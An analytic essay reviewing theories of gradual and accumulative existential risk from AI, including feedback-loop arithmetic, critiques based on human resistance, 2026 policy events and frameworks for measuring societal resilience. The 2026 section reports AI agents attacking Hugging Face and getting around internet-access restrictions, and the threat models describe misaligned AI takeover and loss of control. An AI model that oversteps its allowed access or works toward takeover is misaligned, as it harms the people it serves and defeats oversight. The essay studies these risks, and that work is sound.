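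### Accumulating harm and sudden catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is an event that kills everyone or permanently destroys humanity's potential to thrive. In the usual AI scenario, it happens suddenly, when a superintelligent system pursues the wrong goal and removes anyone who could interfere. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this a "decisive" risk and contrasts it with an "accumulative" one. In the second, many smaller disruptions weaken a society's ability to recover, until some trigger causes a collapse that people can't reverse. She compares this to climate change, where emissions that each seem minor can together do irreversible damage.

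She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have made it hard to know what is true, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down already unstable financial markets, people riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Countries busy with their own crises can't organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

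Under Kasirzadeh's theory, a modest shock could destroy a weakened society. This example is less convincing than it could be because its trigger, a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents, would be a disaster even for a healthy society. A shock that societies have survived before, such as an ordinary financial crisis, would test the theory better.

A more general objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, citing COVID-19 as a local crisis that soon disrupted economies everywhere. But the same connections helped scientists develop and test vaccines within a year. Because connections spread help as well as damage, they aren't enough to show that a collapse would be permanent.

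*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) makes the related argument that AI causes several kinds of harm, that these harms interact so that the total is much worse than the sum of the parts, and that the result causes or amounts to an existential catastrophe. The paper assumes that no single actor dominates the world at the start, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI system tries to acquire unlimited resources. Its argument therefore doesn't depend on a hostile superintelligence, as the decisive scenario does.

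The effects interact mainly by damaging a society's ability to solve problems. Suppose a government can handle 100 units of trouble at once, and a wave of cyberattacks and a surge in unemployment each cause 60. It could deal with either one alone, but if both arrive together, 20 units go unaddressed. Bales points to the British health service, which had little capacity for anything else at the peaks of the COVID-19 pandemic.

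AI could also reduce the capacity itself. Bales suggests that inequality could cause unrest and weaken the state, that disinformation could stop people from agreeing on what is wrong, and that rich people could protect themselves from the harm, leaving them little reason to act. For example, they could go to a private hospital if the public one shut down.

Bales describes three ways these effects could lead to catastrophe. A few people or countries could gain extreme power, AI systems could come to make most of the important decisions, or a misaligned system could take over a society too divided to resist. The third combines gradual and sudden risks, because years of accumulated damage could make a takeover easier.

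| | What starts it? | How does it spread? | How does it end? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decisive event | One extremely capable AI system | The system quickly reaches everything it needs | Extinction or permanent loss of control |
| Accumulative risk | Many AI systems, each causing local disruption | Disruptions amplify one another within and between sectors | A trigger causes collapse |
| Polycrisis | Several kinds of harm from AI | Some harms leave society less able to deal with others | Extreme power, loss of control or takeover |
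| Gradual disempowerment | AI replaces people | Loss of influence in one system weakens it in others | Institutions continue without serving people |

Kasirzadeh and Bales offer scenarios rather than forecasts. Bales compares the exercise to NASA listing the ways a mission could fail, and claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve study. He also admits that harms can reduce one another. For example, a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other damage. He sets such cases aside because he wants to understand how things could go badly wrong. This is reasonable for planning, but we can't tell from his argument how likely the bad outcome is.

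### A loop with two links

Simple arithmetic shows why it matters how strongly one system affects another. Suppose a shock reduces people's economic influence by 1 unit, and half of any economic loss carries over into politics. People then lose 0.5 units of political influence. If half of that carries back, they lose another 0.25 units of economic influence, then another 0.0625, and so on. The total economic loss is:

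1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 1.33

The loop makes the original shock a third worse before dying out. In general, if the first link passes on a fraction *a* and the second a fraction *b*, the final loss is 1 / (1 − *ab*) times the original shock, as long as *ab* is between −1 and 1.

| Economy to politics (*a*) | Politics to economy (*b*) | Final economic loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.33 |
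| 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 10.3 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | Grows without limit |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

If each link passes on 1.1 units for every unit it receives, each round is bigger than the last. In practice, this growth would stop when people had no influence left to lose or when something changed the links.

In the last row, voters who lose economic influence organise and gain 0.5 units of political influence. They use it to win back some of what they lost, so the economic loss settles at 0.8, less than the original shock.

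Nobody has measured the real values, and a rough measurement would not be enough. An estimate of 0.9 for each link, give or take 0.2, would be consistent with anything from a doubling of the original loss to a loss without limit. Bales similarly says that loops are most worrying if they fade slowly or not at all. Kasirzadeh says researchers still have to build and validate models of such feedback.

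*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, a workshop paper by Sahoo (2026), attempts a more detailed model. In it, governments keep responding to visible crises and neglecting slower problems, so they gradually lose the experts who could have prevented the next crisis and then rely more on AI. Sahoo reports that people's capacity to contest AI decisions falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if governments adopt some standard safeguards. Because these figures come from a simulation rather than data on real institutions, they show only what follows from Sahoo's assumptions.

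### What if people fight back?

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh treat people as onlookers while technology changes their lives. On his account, their scenarios leave out the effects marked with minus signs in the table.

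Jedlička has many historical examples of resistance to draw on. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike, partly over AI, and demanded rules on its use. Jedlička notes that the workers AI threatens today are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were.

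People also react to what they believe will happen. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. But if enough people believe that superintelligence is coming and will harm them, they may force governments to stop it, and the prediction would then turn out to be false. Jedlička calls this kind of upheaval a "social singularity", an abrupt change in society that happens because people expect a technological breakthrough, whether or not the breakthrough ever arrives.

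He expects the outcome to differ between countries. The European Union has a stronger tradition of worker protection than the United States, so it may absorb job losses better, and China's government can control both the technology and the public debate about it. These differences are a problem for the claim that disempowerment would be global, although a country that restrained AI might still have to compete with others that didn't.

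Jedlička overstates how one-sided the scenarios are. Kasirzadeh mentions temporary recoveries and asks when negative feedback would become too weak to contain the damage. She also describes citizens resisting surveillance, but in her example the government responds with more surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues also consider protest, and argue that AI could help the state predict and suppress it. They therefore disagree with Jedlička largely about whether resistance would work.

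Resistance does not always reduce the harm. If voters gain political influence and pass strict labour laws, and companies respond by automating faster to avoid them, both links become −0.5. The two minus signs cancel, so the economic loss is 1.33 again, as if nobody had resisted. Resistance can also overshoot. If the link from politics to the economy is −1.1 and the link from the economy to politics is 1.1, the loss swings back and forth by growing amounts, which looks more like a series of revolutions and counter-revolutions than a stable society.

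Jedlička accepts much of this. He writes that present protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, that failed uprisings can strengthen those in power, and that nobody can predict when a major conflict will come. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect on the machines. His critique gives good reason to doubt that people would drift passively into disempowerment, but it does not show that they would avoid it.

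### The reaction in 2026

Some of the strongest reactions in 2026 came from AI companies. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that in August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the company paused training that prepared its latest models for release. In September an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI paused further training and other work with its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

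In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower frontier AI development. He proposed that AI companies have outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate and that countries cooperate. Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026) that Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

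State governments have acted too. New York's RAISE Act, a law on the most advanced AI models, takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's rules are part of the reason OpenAI resumed covering manipulation in its safety documents.

The federal government has mostly taken the opposite, permissive approach. President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026), and the White House accord he signed with AI companies that day is voluntary. But an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI companies, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

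These events support Jedlička's claim that AI provokes opposition and that the opposition provokes a response. They are weaker evidence that society would resist a gradual loss of influence. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents in which agents did something plainly forbidden. No comparable incident alerts people when a benefits office stops training officials or a company hires fewer beginners. Sahoo describes a similar pattern, in which visible crises get attention but slow damage does not.

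It is also unclear how much the reaction slowed development. METR's assessment of Anthropic in October found that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast as a year earlier. A pause at one company may have little effect on the overall pace if another is speeding up. The events of 2026 therefore suggest that some of the links are negative, but not how strong they are.

### Measuring how well a society could cope

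The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* approaches the question from the other side, by asking how well a country could withstand harm from AI. It divides the answer into three parts:

- **Vulnerability** covers conditions that make harm more likely or worse, such as poverty, weak public services or heavy reliance on digital systems.
- **Coping capacity** covers what a country can use straight after a shock, such as emergency services, medical stockpiles and cybersecurity staff.
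- **Adaptive capacity** covers longer-term measures, such as training more specialists or protecting power grids. It includes changes that reshape institutions permanently, for example by using AI to detect disease outbreaks.

Assessors choose indicators for each part and fill them in from statistics, expert judgement or questionnaires. A developer could then use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs in different countries. If hospitals in one country were easy to hack, for example, the developer might make its model refuse more requests there.

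The trial on Australia used public data on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. It suggested that the country could improve its medical stockpiles, screening of people who buy dangerous materials, and supply of cybersecurity workers. The researchers did not give Australia an overall score. Without a definition of adequate resilience or comparable assessments of other countries, they couldn't say whether its performance was good enough.

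Both risks in the trial are sudden shocks. The researchers left loss of control out of the framework because they thought it was not yet defined precisely enough to measure. They suggest that later versions could include excessive reliance on AI and loss of skills, which would bring the framework closer to covering the slow harms that most worry Kulveit and colleagues.

Companies also affect a country's resilience. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapts the framework to businesses that deploy AI agents and applies it to Microsoft's public documents. In this version, a company adds to vulnerability when more people and essential services come to depend on its product. It adds to coping capacity by offering tools that detect failures, and to adaptive capacity by publishing what went wrong so that others can avoid it. Public documents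 can show that a company offers a monitoring tool, but they are poor evidence of whether customers use it.

Simons and colleagues also warn that talk of resilience can excuse companies too easily. If society is expected to adapt to whatever companies release, the people who suffer the harm also have to prevent it. Simons and colleagues partly address this by assessing the companies' own contribution.

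Neither version can yet predict what will happen to a society. A snapshot might show that a country has good courts, low unemployment and a trusted press, but not how much the others would suffer if one of these got worse. Researchers would need to measure the same countries repeatedly and see, for example, whether people in regions that lose jobs to AI later lose political influence, and whether that leads to further job losses. They would also have to separate the effects of AI from those of ordinary recessions, which can damage employment and trust at the same time.

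Most of the data needed to study how these effects interact don't exist. *Navigating the uncharted*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that reliable evidence is lacking on how people use advanced AI in different sectors and what effects it has. Usage reports from developers and public agencies would fill part of the gap.

Researchers would then have to check whether the scores predict anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. If assessors had scored each country beforehand, they could have compared the scores with how quickly services recovered. They could do the same for the next large AI failure, but a match would only show that the framework predicts recovery from sudden shocks. Testing it on a slow loss of influence would take many years,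 and by then some of the loss might be hard to reverse.
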